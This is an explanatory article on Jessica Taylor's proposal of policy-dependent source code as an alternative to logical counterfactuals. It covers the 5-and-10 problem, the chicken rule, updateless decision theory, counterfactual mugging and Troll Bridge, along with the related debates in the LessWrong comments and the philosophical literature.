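# Jessica Taylor's policy-dependent source code as an alternative to logical counterfactuals

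## Why is it hard for an agent that knows its own program to ask "what if I had acted otherwise?"

Policy-dependent source code is a position in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. It addresses what an agent that knows its own program can mean by "I could have acted otherwise". On this view, if the agent had acted differently, it would have had a different program and would have seen that different program when it inspected itself. Jessica Taylor proposed the view in 2020 in "Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals", a post on the forum LessWrong. She offered it as one of two possible replacements for an older idea, the logical counterfactual. The other, counterfactual nonrealism, denies that there is any fact about what would have happened.

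The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes counterfactuals as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities, such as a world in which nobody ever colonized the Americas. That world never existed, but its description is consistent. Taylor's post begins with a case where the description contradicts itself.

A robot studies physics, discovers that it is a robot, and reads its own source code, which Taylor calls "A". Source code here means the program that fixes what the robot does for every possible input. (A policy is more abstract: a function from everything the agent might have observed so far to an action. Many different programs can implement the same policy.) The robot believes that it can take either of two actions, X or Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A on the observations it had when it chose, and the simulation returns X, as one would expect.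 Yet the robot remembers thinking that Y was open to it, and it would like to go on believing that. If Y was open, then there is some possible world, with the same physics and the same observations, in which the robot takes Y. Here is what that world has to contain:

1. The robot's program is A, and the robot has made the same observations as before.
2. The robot takes Y, so A returns Y on those observations.
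3. A is a fixed computation. Anyone who works through its steps on those observations gets X, in this world or any other, just as 7 times 8 comes to 56 in all of them.
4. X and Y are different actions, so A both returns Y and does not return Y.

A supposed world like this, in which a fixed computation returns something other than what it in fact returns, is a logical counterfactual. It contains a contradiction, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Let P be "A returns Y". Since P holds in the supposed world, "P or Q" holds there too, for any Q. But not-P also holds there, so Q must be true. The same proof works whether Q is "the robot gets a million dollars" or "the robot gets nothing", and a world in which both are true doesn't help in deciding whether Y would have been a good idea.

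People do seem able to do some reasoning of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the widely disbelieved conjecture that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It makes sense to say that the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP, and this would still seem right after someone proved the conjecture false. Formally, though, anything follows from a falsehood, so the claim would then be no better than any other claim about what would happen if P = NP.

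### What the standard theories do with an untaken action

The robot asks its question after acting, but an agent faces the same question before acting, because to choose X over Y for a reason, it must estimate what would happen if it chose Y. The two best-known decision theories each have a way to make that estimate.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. For each action Y, it conditions its probabilities on the sentence "I take Y" and calculates the expected result. If the agent already knows that it won't take Y, the sentence has probability zero, and the usual formula for a conditional probability gives 0/0. A little doubt about its own behaviour makes the formula defined but doesn't make the answer sensible. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that is almost certain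 to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent is damaged and would pay a lot for a reset, so the best action looks bad because of its cause rather than its effects.

Causal decision theory (CDT) avoids this contradiction by cutting the connection between the program and the action. The agent draws a causal graph, removes the arrows that lead into its own action, sets the action to Y, and works out what follows downstream. But other things in the world may depend on the same program, and the cut leaves those dependencies in place.

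Soares and Fallenstein's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner assumes its twin cooperates with a fixed probability p, and calculates that cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1. So it defects, its twin does too, and they get 1 each. The calculation relied on cases in which two copies of one program do different things given the same input. Many decision theorists think defecting against one's own copy is rational, but Soares and Fallenstein think it is a mistake.

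Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make highly capable AI systems safe. They wanted an exact statement of what the best decision is, even one that no computer could run, so that practical methods would have something definite to approximate. From the twin case they concluded that an agent should imagine changing the output of its decision algorithm rather than the movement of one body. If the algorithm cooperates, both twins cooperate, so the comparison is between 2 and 1. Functional decision theory, a later theory from the same line of work, uses this idea. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent supposes that its algorithm returns something else, and everything that runs the algorithm changes with it.

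That supposition is a logical counterfactual. MIRI's researchers wanted to use logical counterfactuals because the twin case seemed to need them, but they openly said they had no theory of them. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic are broken if a deterministic algorithm returns something it doesn't return, and what happens to other algorithms. An exact copy changes too, and an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time ought to change somehow. They had no rule for a program that only resembles the agent's or relies on a rough model of it, and they doubted whether the question was even meaningful in those cases.

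### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent might try to avoid impossible worlds by asking only what it can prove about each action. The natural tool is the material conditional, which reads "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q" and so doesn't require a world where P is true. But a material conditional is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is.

In the standard test case, an agent that wants money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) works through a version in which the agent and its universe are two short programs, each with access to the code of both. A() is what the agent returns, and U() is what the universe pays, which is 5 if the agent returns 5 and 10 if it returns 10. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the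 $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Surprisingly, the agent does not end up with the $10. To see why, let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. A long enough search reaches it, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
2. The universe then pays 5, which makes the first half of S true.
3. The agent has not returned 10, so the second half of S is a conditional with a false "if" part, and it is true as well.
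4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's formal system contains the code of both programs and can reproduce steps 1 to 3, so this conditional is itself a theorem of the system.
5. Löb's theorem now applies. In symbols it is □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that". If a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. So S has a proof, the search finds it, and the agent takes the $5.

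Löb's theorem implies, surprisingly, that a consistent system can prove "if P is provable then P is true" only when it can also prove P. Here the agent's own code makes that implication provable, because finding a proof of the sentence causes the behaviour that makes it true. The system can therefore prove the sentence itself.

The argument contains no false step. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "if I take 10, I get 0" is true in the only sense the agent uses. It is a spurious counterfactual, a provable but misleading conditional about an action that is true only because the agent doesn't take that action. The sensible conditional, "if I take 10, I get 10", is also provable, directly from the universe's code, and logic alone gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other. More thinking doesn't help either, because the agent finds the bad proof only if it searches long enough.

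The argument depends on details of the agent. This one treats the $10 as a default and acts only on proofs that favour the $5. If the roles were swapped, the same reasoning would lead it to the $10. If an even-handed agent acts on the first proof it finds about both bills, its choice depends on which proof comes first. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that such an agent must also know a good deal about the order of its own search to get from "a proof exists" to "I will find that proof".

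An agent that looks for short proofs first avoids the spurious proof in the simple game, where the legitimate proofs are very short. But Demski and Garrabrant observe that rewriting the universe's program into an equivalent one that is harder to analyse makes the legitimate proofs longer but barely affects the length of the spurious one. Proof length also fails as a general definition of which conditionals are legitimate counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where the less intuitive consequence has the shorter proof, which reasons backwards from the agent's action to the search that caused it.

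Uncertainty helps less than it seems to, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the two bills can still go through the whole argument by assuming that it does. Humans also make odd predictions about options they know they won't take. Someone sure of taking the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind to take the five", but still leaves with $10. The agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option and has no way to notice that the prediction is absurd.

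The usual patch is the "chicken rule", which Slepnev published in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) and Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov. The paper formalises updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that lets it find out whether any sentence has a proof. It first checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once.

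This rule works, although it sounds perverse. Suppose the system proved "if I take the $10, I get $0". It also proves "if I take the $10, I get $10", so it would prove "I don't take the $10". The agent would take the $10 on finding that proof, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, it therefore can't prove the spurious conditional, and the agent compares the real payoffs.

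Benson-Tilsen objects that this patch makes the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and doubts that an agent free to edit its code would keep the rule. The patch also works poorly for agents that reason with probabilities. But Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of agents that know their search order, only some version of playing chicken guarantees the best result, so these drawbacks may be hard to avoid.

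*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* makes a further objection. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and brain scans prove that it will picture 5. Choosing 10 would require picturing 10, which contradicts the scans, so a spurious conditional follows even though nobody has proved what the agent will choose. This objection seems right for an agent with a limited search. It is weaker against Slepnev's oracle, because a contradiction derived from "I choose 10" gives a proof of "I don't choose 10" in one more step, and the oracle would find that proof.

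Even where the chicken rule works, it protects an agent only while it is deciding, by preventing its proof system from proving what it will choose. Taylor's robot has already run A and seen X come out, so every material conditional that begins "if A had returned Y" is true simply because A did not return Y. The same problem arises when one agent evaluates another. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low" in a setting where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. A proof-searching evaluator that considers Med before High rates Med the best option, because the program provably never chooses Med, which makes "if it chose Med, it would get 3" a theorem.

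### Can the hypothetical be kept separate?

One commenter on Taylor's post argued that the difficulty is imaginary, since people think about things that didn't happen all the time without any trouble. In the commenter's view, a hypothetical is consistent with itself even though it conflicts with what actually happened. A contradiction appears only when someone mixes the hypothetical into their model of the real world, and they can avoid this by considering it in isolation, as a programmer runs untrusted code in a sandbox.

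This is surely correct for most hypotheticals, and it is why imagining the Americas uncolonized causes no trouble. Taylor replied that the robot's case is different because the contradiction comes from inside the sandbox. Even if the sandbox contains only A's code, the observations, and the assumption that A returns Y, anyone can compute from the code and observations that A returns X, without looking at the real world.

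The commenter objected that this assumes a deterministic agent, perfect knowledge of its code, and a hypothetical worked out in full detail. Taylor agreed about the first two, but said that people have a reason to want logical counterfactuals only under those conditions. That seems fair, though the commenter is still right that an agent that hasn't yet run A can consider both outcomes without contradiction. This stops being true once the agent knows the result, and the robot has already done the computation. To imagine taking Y without contradiction, it has to drop an assumption, and the obvious candidate is that its program is A.

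## How does policy-dependent source code answer the question, and how is it related to updateless decision theory?

Taylor drops that assumption. In her argument, a robot that chooses differently must also have a different program:

1. A program fixes one action for every possible series of observations, so it implements exactly one policy. (This assumes that the program always halts.) Two different policies can't share a program.
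2. The robot's observations include its own source code, "A", and its actual policy takes X after them. Any policy that takes Y after the same observations is a different policy.
3. If the robot had had a policy of that kind, its program would have been something other than A. Call it B.
4. A robot that runs B and inspects itself sees "B", so it would not have seen "A".

Taylor concludes that the robot's question contained a mistake. The robot asked what would have happened if it had seen "A" and then taken Y. That changes the policy but keeps an observation that only the old policy's program would produce. If the observation changes along with the policy, the robot in the hypothetical world has a different program that really does return Y, so nobody has to imagine A returning Y.

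Step 4 relies on the robot reading its code correctly. One commenter objected that observations can be false, and that somebody might gain by showing a robot the wrong program. False reports don't bring the contradiction back, because running B on the false report "your program is A" is an ordinary computation that returns Y. They do complicate the argument, since seeing "A" no longer makes the robot certain that its program is A.

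### An illustration with two programs

Suppose program A always takes X, which is worth $5, and program B always takes Y, which is worth $10. Each agent sees its true program.

| Policy | Program | What the agent sees | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | A | "A" | X | $5 |
| Always Y | B | "B" | Y | $10 |

Both rows describe consistent worlds, and "always Y" is the better policy. Someone who has already worked out that A returns X can still compare the two policies, because the "always Y" row doesn't require A to return Y. The spurious conditional from the 5-and-10 problem, "if A returns Y, the payoff is 0", is still true, but it doesn't apply to a world where the program is B.

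The comparison can't turn A into B. A robot that runs A takes X whatever the table shows, and the table only lets it judge coherently that Y would have been better. But an agent whose program chooses by making the comparison takes Y.

With two possible observations and two actions, there are also two mixed policies. One of them is to take Y on seeing "A" and X on seeing "B". Neither program A nor program B implements this policy, because A takes X on seeing "A" and B takes Y on seeing "B". The policy therefore needs a third program, C. An agent that runs C sees "C", so the policy must also cover that observation. If the policy prescribes X there, the agent takes X and gets $5, and the instruction to take Y on seeing "A" never applies. Taylor's general point is that an agent's action depends directly on what its policy prescribes for the program it would really see. The action depends on the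 rest of the policy only indirectly, because the whole policy determines which program that is.

Adding more programs doesn't cover every policy. For any list of programs that always give an answer, the policy "on seeing a program, do the opposite of what that program does when it sees itself" disagrees with each program on the list about at least one observation, that program's own code. For a list of just A and B, this is the mixed policy above. This is true even if the list contains every program that always gives an answer, since a program D that computed the policy would have to do the opposite of what D does on seeing "D". So some policies aren't computed by any program, and an agent that reasons in Taylor's way can't consider them.

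### What the agent sees can depend on what it does later

The robot reads its code before it chooses, but on Taylor's view that code depends on what the robot would choose, including after observations it never makes. This conflicts with the assumption that what an agent sees up to a given time depends only on its actions before that time. Taylor calls this assumption linear interactive causality, and in the comments she identified it with the structure of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which a hidden state responds to each action in turn, so no action can affect an earlier observation.

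Giving up the assumption doesn't require a signal to travel back in time. The program exists before the robot reads it and before the robot acts, and it determines what happens at both points, so supposing a different later choice means supposing a different program from the start.

Giving up the assumption of linear interactive causality makes the analysis harder, which Taylor describes as the main problem with her view. An agent can no longer treat its past as settled and compare only the actions that remain, so it has to compare whole policies, including the parts that concern earlier or merely possible observations. Taylor suggests looking for simpler classes of environment where the assumption is safe, as long as nobody applies it to an agent learning its own source code.

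### Why Taylor pairs the view with UDT

Updateless decision theory already compares whole policies. Wei Dai introduced it in 2009, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write its rule as

π* = argmax_π E_p(u | π* = π)

Here π* is the agent's policy, π ranges over the candidate policies, u is the payoff, and p is the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before it observes anything. The agent calculates the payoff it would expect if each candidate were its policy, and adopts the candidate with the highest expected payoff. It never updates p on what it observes.

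Dai's first version of updateless decision theory had the agent choose its action for each observation separately. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, learns that it is on its second turn, and chooses a button again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, pressing red probably brings $5 and pressing green probably brings nothing, so it presses red. Dai fixed this in 2010 by having the agent choose its whole policy at once, so it presses green twice. Taylor's proposal matches this later version.

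Dai was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). As Taylor uses the term, a TDT agent first updates on its observations and then picks the best action, taking into account the logical consequences of its program choosing that action. The two theories recommend different actions in counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor of the agent's behaviour, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows all of this.

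Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying costs $100. A TDT agent that has seen heads refuses. It takes into account that Omega's prediction depends on its program, but the prediction matters only after tails, and the agent has ruled tails out. A UDT agent pays because it still judges policies by the probabilities it had before the toss.

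A TDT agent that knew the game was coming would therefore want to bind itself to pay, but would want to escape that commitment once it saw heads. Taylor counts this dynamic inconsistency against TDT. Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT agent, which chooses its whole policy, never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself, provided that payoffs depend only on how the agent effectively behaves.

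Taylor calls UDT the most natural partner for her view because one supposes an entire policy to be different. Updating also causes a more specific problem. If an agent updates on "my program is A" and can work out what A does, only A's own policy remains, and the agent has nothing to compare it with. It therefore needs to compare policies without first updating on that observation.

The proposal also gives UDT an account of what would follow from each policy, which the rule above requires and UDT lacks. In what Taylor calls "dualistic" problems, the description separates the agent from its environment and specifies what each policy leads to. The robot, however, is part of the physical world it studies, and that world's laws and history determine the robot's policy. Taylor suggests reading "suppose my policy were π" as "suppose I had a program that computes π". In a reply under the post, she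 described this as a way to interpret UDT when physics is deterministic and knowable. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, an agent that would pay and an agent that would refuse have different programs, so a predictor that reads programs makes different predictions about them.

Demski and colleagues handle the same difficulty differently. The condition "π* = π" in their formula is false for every candidate except one. They treat π* as a term in the agent's own language, roughly "my policy", and point out that the condition isn't a contradiction for an agent that doesn't already know the details of its policy. That doesn't obviously help Taylor's robot, which has already run its program.

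### The comparison with quasi-Bayesianism

Another commenter thought that quasi-Bayesianism, now better known as infra-Bayesianism, had essentially solved the problem of counterfactuals. This approach gives an agent a set of possible environments instead of a single probability distribution, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. The commenter claimed that such an agent behaves like a UDT agent whenever payoffs depend on a prediction of its behaviour, and that the source code in Taylor's problem plays the same role as Omega.

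Taylor agreed that the approaches were similar. Learning "my source code is A" is much like learning "Omega predicts that I will do whatever A does". An agent comparing policies in Omega's game has to imagine a different prediction for each policy, just as Taylor's robot has to imagine finding a different program for each. The commenter accepted the analogy in the sense that the worst-case environment also depends on the policy.

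*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) contains a recent version of the procedure. The agent associates each candidate policy π with a set of environments, Ψ(π). It scores π by its lowest expected reward across those environments and selects the policy with the highest score. If the set contains only one environment, the score is an ordinary expected value. In the two-program illustration, Ψ("always X") would contain the world with program A, and Ψ("always Y") would contain the world with program B.

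The two approaches do seem alike, but mostly in what they take as given. The infra-Bayesian agent needs Ψ before it can compare anything, and the formula doesn't explain why a particular environment belongs with a particular policy. Taylor's agent likewise needs a world model that maps each policy to the observations the agent should expect. Taylor thought physics would constrain this model without fully determining it.

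### Should the agent ignore mathematical facts as well?

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, was at first unsympathetic to the proposal and raised a dilemma in the comments. If the agent is updateless about logic as well as observations, it has to rely on its initial guesses about what each program does. There is no reason to expect those guesses to be good, because working out a program's behaviour takes reasoning. If the agent is instead logically updateful, meaning that it uses mathematical facts as it proves them, spurious counterfactuals and the chicken rule seem to return.

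Taylor answered that the agent should be logically updateful but updateless about observations. In the two-program illustration, it may use the facts that A returns X and B returns Y, and it sets aside only the observation that its own program is A. It can then suppose "I take Y" without contradicting anything it has proved, because the supposition implies that its program isn't A.

She also argued that this makes the chicken rule unnecessary. A spurious counterfactual needs a proof of "I will take X", which works by showing that A returns X. An agent that accepts her view believes that it would have a different program if it didn't take X, so the proof doesn't stop it from evaluating Y. This looks like a good reply to the original 5-and-10 problem, though it depends heavily on the model used to predict what would happen under the other program. Taylor claimed that incoherence is a known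 obstacle to a theory of logical counterfactuals but not to her own theory, which she didn't claim was finished.

Demski found the idea more plausible after the exchange, but still disliked treating uncertainty about mathematics so differently from uncertainty about the world. The two can be hard to separate. If the robot runs A on a physical computer and reads "X" off the screen, it learns a mathematical fact by observation, and two different instructions apply under Taylor's rule.

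The split also causes a problem in a variant of counterfactual mugging where Omega uses the parity of a distant digit of π as the coin. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit would like to commit to paying. Once it calculates the digit and finds that it lost, a logically updateful agent refuses, so dynamic inconsistency returns. An older LessWrong post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, argues that consistency seems to require an unchanging "logical prior", with the agent paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. But to pay for that reason, the agent has to give weight to a world where the digit has the other parity, which is a logical counterfactual. Someone who wants to get rid of logical counterfactuals therefore has good reason to accept the inconsistency.

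Another critic of updatelessness about mathematics is Cole Wyeth, who objects in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that it could leave an agent following a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Logical induction, the best-known account of how an agent's mathematical beliefs should develop, doesn't remove this worry. Taylor was one of its five authors. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it, the agent sets a price on each mathematical sentence, like the price of a stock, and revises the prices daily as a slow process of deduction turns up theorems. The price of a sentence such as "program B returns Y" gives the agent a degree of confidence before it has a proof, which is useful if the agent is logically updateful. An agent that is updateless about logic would have to go back to the earliest prices, and Demski and colleagues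 call that starting point "terrible", since those prices can be almost anything.

They would like such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous, and they illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging that uses an ordinary coin. The agent pays $10 after heads for the chance of $100 after tails. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay when the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to extend this approach to mathematics, partly because it's unclear what counts as an "observation" when an agent has merely thought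 for longer.

### What the prior should contain

An agent that follows Taylor's advice about logic still relies permanently on its prior about the world. It can use evidence, though, because its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. In an example from Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), an agent thinks it equally likely that people value rainbows or puppies, and it will soon be able to find out which. Making rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, making puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and making the wrong thing is worth nothing. The policy "find out, then make the right thing" has an expected value of 95, against 50 for always making rainbows, so a UDT agent chooses to find out.

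The result changes if people who value something also care about how much of it exists in the worlds that didn't come about. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies, an average of 100. Finding out what people value still averages 95. So the UDT agent makes rainbows even after learning for certain that people want puppies.

One commenter thought this was the right answer, because under both hypotheses it doesn't matter which world the agent is in, and rainbows take fewer resources. Demski replied that rainbows are fine if the 50% describes what people want, but if it describes ignorance about a fact, the agent has discarded knowledge that would have prevented a disaster.

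LessWrong's reference page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) states the general complaint that UDT, "in some senses, does not learn". Martín Soto similarly argued in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that updatelessness is exactly right for maximising value according to a given prior, but that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they stay stuck with bad priors.

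It is also unclear which prior the agent should use. Wyeth reports finding no agreement among updateless decision theorists about how early the prior should be, and thinks the original idea may have been to use one from before the agent existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) raised the same problem for people. Someone who resolves today to be updateless with respect to their current beliefs could later reason that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about the idea, and so should use the beliefs they had then.

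A partial remedy is to let the prior change for some reasons but not others. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, and then reassess its plans using the revised prior. This would matter for Taylor's robot, which might never have thought of some of the programs it could have had. In later comments, Clifton also allows revisions based on philosophical reflection about how to set priors. However, Clifton is not committed to updatelessness in general, and doubts that optimising by one's prior is clearly better than updating.

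*Geometric UDT* treats the choice of prior as a bargain between hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the agent calculates how much better a policy would do, if that hypothesis is true, than the fallback of acting as an agent that updates would. It then chooses the policy for which the product of these gains is largest. The bargain excludes always making rainbows, because that policy would lose the 90 that the fallback gets if the puppy hypothesis is true. Demski shows that the chosen policy is still the best one by some prior, though not by the agent's honest one. The method breaks down when two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that any gain under one is a loss under the other. The product then can't rise above zero, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer even a policy that would do better under every other hypothesis and no worse under those two.

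## Which other program should the agent imagine, and does imagining it lead to good decisions?

An agent that has settled on a prior still needs to know what would follow from each policy. On Taylor's view, that depends on which program the agent would have had. This was easy to determine in the two-program example because only one of the programs takes Y, but in reality countless programs do. A commenter called sublation objected that Taylor's view doesn't determine which of them the agent would have had, so the robot's question still has no definite answer.

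The objection matters because Taylor recommended her view partly as a solution to a problem she called global accounting. She wanted people to be able to judge an agent's choice from outside, or later, by standards that don't shift with what the judge knows. But two judges who imagine different replacement programs may disagree about whether Y would have been better.

Taylor conceded the point, but replied that the choice of program makes no difference in most decision problems, and that in some others there is a family of programs one can assume. She admitted that theoretical problems remain. She wanted to deny that there are facts about logical counterfactuals while accepting that there are facts about some other counterfactuals.

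Her reply works whenever the payoff depends only on the action, since every program that takes the $10 bill gets $10. But suppose someone pays a $20 bonus to robots with fewer than a thousand lines of code. A short program that takes the bill gets $30 and a long one gets $10, even if they implement the same policy. The agent could average the payoffs of the programs it might have had, but the accuracy of that average would depend on the probabilities it gave them.

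### Changing as little of the program as possible

James Koppel, a programming-languages researcher who posts as Darmani, suggested that the robot imagine a program A′ that is identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation. He based this on Judea Pearl's account of causal counterfactuals, in which one infers the background conditions from what actually happened, keeps them fixed, changes one variable directly, and works out the consequences.

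*A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, by Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, describes a programming language that can do this. In one example, a player picks a number, the computer draws a number from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two differ by at most 1. The player picked 1 and lost, so the computer must have drawn 3, 4, 5 or 6. With the same draw, picking 4 would have won in three of those four cases, so the probability that 4 would have won is ¾.

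For the robot, the equivalent is to change one instruction and leave the rest of the world the same. The new instruction has to refer to the program's own code, whatever that turns out to be. If it were "on seeing 'A', take Y", it would never apply, because a robot that runs A′ sees "A′".

Taylor accepted A′ as the version of her proposal that changes the code least, and thought the basic idea was sound. But elsewhere in the discussion she warned that inserting special cases into the code is a "stupid" way to evaluate a counterfactual, and that an agent that does this could do badly on a problem called Troll Bridge.

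### Troll Bridge

Demski presented this problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credited the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge blows up, and 0 for not crossing.

In the first version, the agent proves statements in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for arithmetic. It takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and by default it doesn't cross. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, so its proofs give no reason to act. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

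1. Suppose that PA proves S and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if PA has also proved that crossing brings a better payoff.
3. PA can check the computation that led the agent to cross, so it also proves "the agent crosses". It therefore proves that the payoff is −10 and that it is something else, which makes PA inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if PA proves S, then S is true.
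5. PA can reproduce this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent doesn't cross.

Not crossing is understandable, because the agent acts only on proofs and a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed seems wrong, because crossing can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

The agent's failure to cross is harder to excuse in a version with probabilities. This agent follows a chicken rule: if it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it stays away even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion. It should weigh that loss against the 10 it could gain by crossing safely.

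Repeated safe crossings don't solve the problem. Demski describes an agent based on logical induction that sometimes crosses at random. It may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning in the first version was sane, because if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe. That means it has proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player should work out what a move leads to without assuming "I'd be insane to play this, so the rest of my moves will be terrible". Otherwise the player may avoid a good move that looks insane only because the player avoids it.

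All the versions in Demski's post depend on some form of chicken rule. Agents need the rule to block spurious proofs, but it makes them vulnerable to the troll. Taylor's agent doesn't need the rule, because it can suppose that it crosses even after proving that A doesn't.

The troll can still lead the agent to a bad decision if the agent imagines the wrong program. Suppose that A doesn't cross, and that it evaluates crossing by imagining A′, which is A with the added instruction "cross this bridge". A′ crosses only because of that instruction, which is a dumb reason, so the troll blows up the bridge and A concludes that it was right not to cross. If A had instead imagined a program that crosses after weighing the risks, the troll would have left the bridge intact.

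In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski notes that a decision theory with its own notion of counterfactuals, whether based on physical causality or something else, passes Troll Bridge easily. Such an agent can accept the proof of the material conditional "if I cross, the bridge explodes" and still deny that the bridge would explode if it crossed. Taylor's agent could do this too, but only with a good rule for choosing which program to imagine.

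### What else would have to be different?

Demski asked whether Taylor had only moved the contradiction further back, since a robot that runs B doesn't fit with a history in which programmers wrote A. Taylor answered that the history would differ too. A robot that found "B" should expect to learn that its programmers had written B and that something had led them to do so. Traced back far enough, the difference would come from different initial conditions, laws of physics or random events, or from a different answer to which agent in the world the robot is. She thought this hadn't yet led to a contradiction, though she hadn't worked out the theory.

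Philosophers have long disagreed about the same choice, though Taylor and Demski didn't discuss their dispute. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the initial conditions of the universe together settle everything anyone does. So if someone had acted otherwise, the laws or the initial conditions would have been different. David Lewis held that there would have been a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, shortly before the act. In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), Cian Dorr argues that history would have been different all the way back, though typically only very slightly until shortly before the act.

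Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, shows why both answers cause trouble for causal decision theory. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in state c. You must choose one of two bets:

| Bet | If the universe began in c | If it began otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10 | $0 |
| b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a seems obviously better, but causal decision theory recommends b if choosing differently would have required a different beginning. If you take a, you get $10 but would have got $11 from b. If you take b, you get $1 but would have got nothing from a. So b pays $1 more than a, whichever bet you are going to take. Lewis's answer leads to the same result for a bet on whether a miracle ever happens.

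The example doesn't transfer directly to Taylor's agent, which isn't a causal reasoner and, being updateless, wouldn't start out certain of c. But if the agent supposes that any program that takes b comes from a different beginning, it will make a similar mistake and credit b with the $11.

Gallow keeps both the intuition that the laws would still have held if you had chosen differently and the intuition that the initial conditions would have been the same. To avoid a contradiction, Gallow denies that these two claims imply that both would have been true together. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), Gallow evaluates each claim in a small causal model, and no single model may contain the choice, the laws and the initial conditions, because the laws and initial conditions together determine the choice.

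One of Schwarz's eleven objections to Gallow's theory concerns bets. On the theory, you should accept a bet that wins $1 if there is no miracle and loses $1 if there is one, and also a bet that wins or loses $1 depending on whether the universe began in c. But the theory doesn't settle whether you should accept a single bet that combines them, even though it pays exactly the same. This seems a serious problem for a theory of choice. Taylor's approach avoids it because she wants each imagined world to be consistent as a whole, but she then has to say what else in that world is different.

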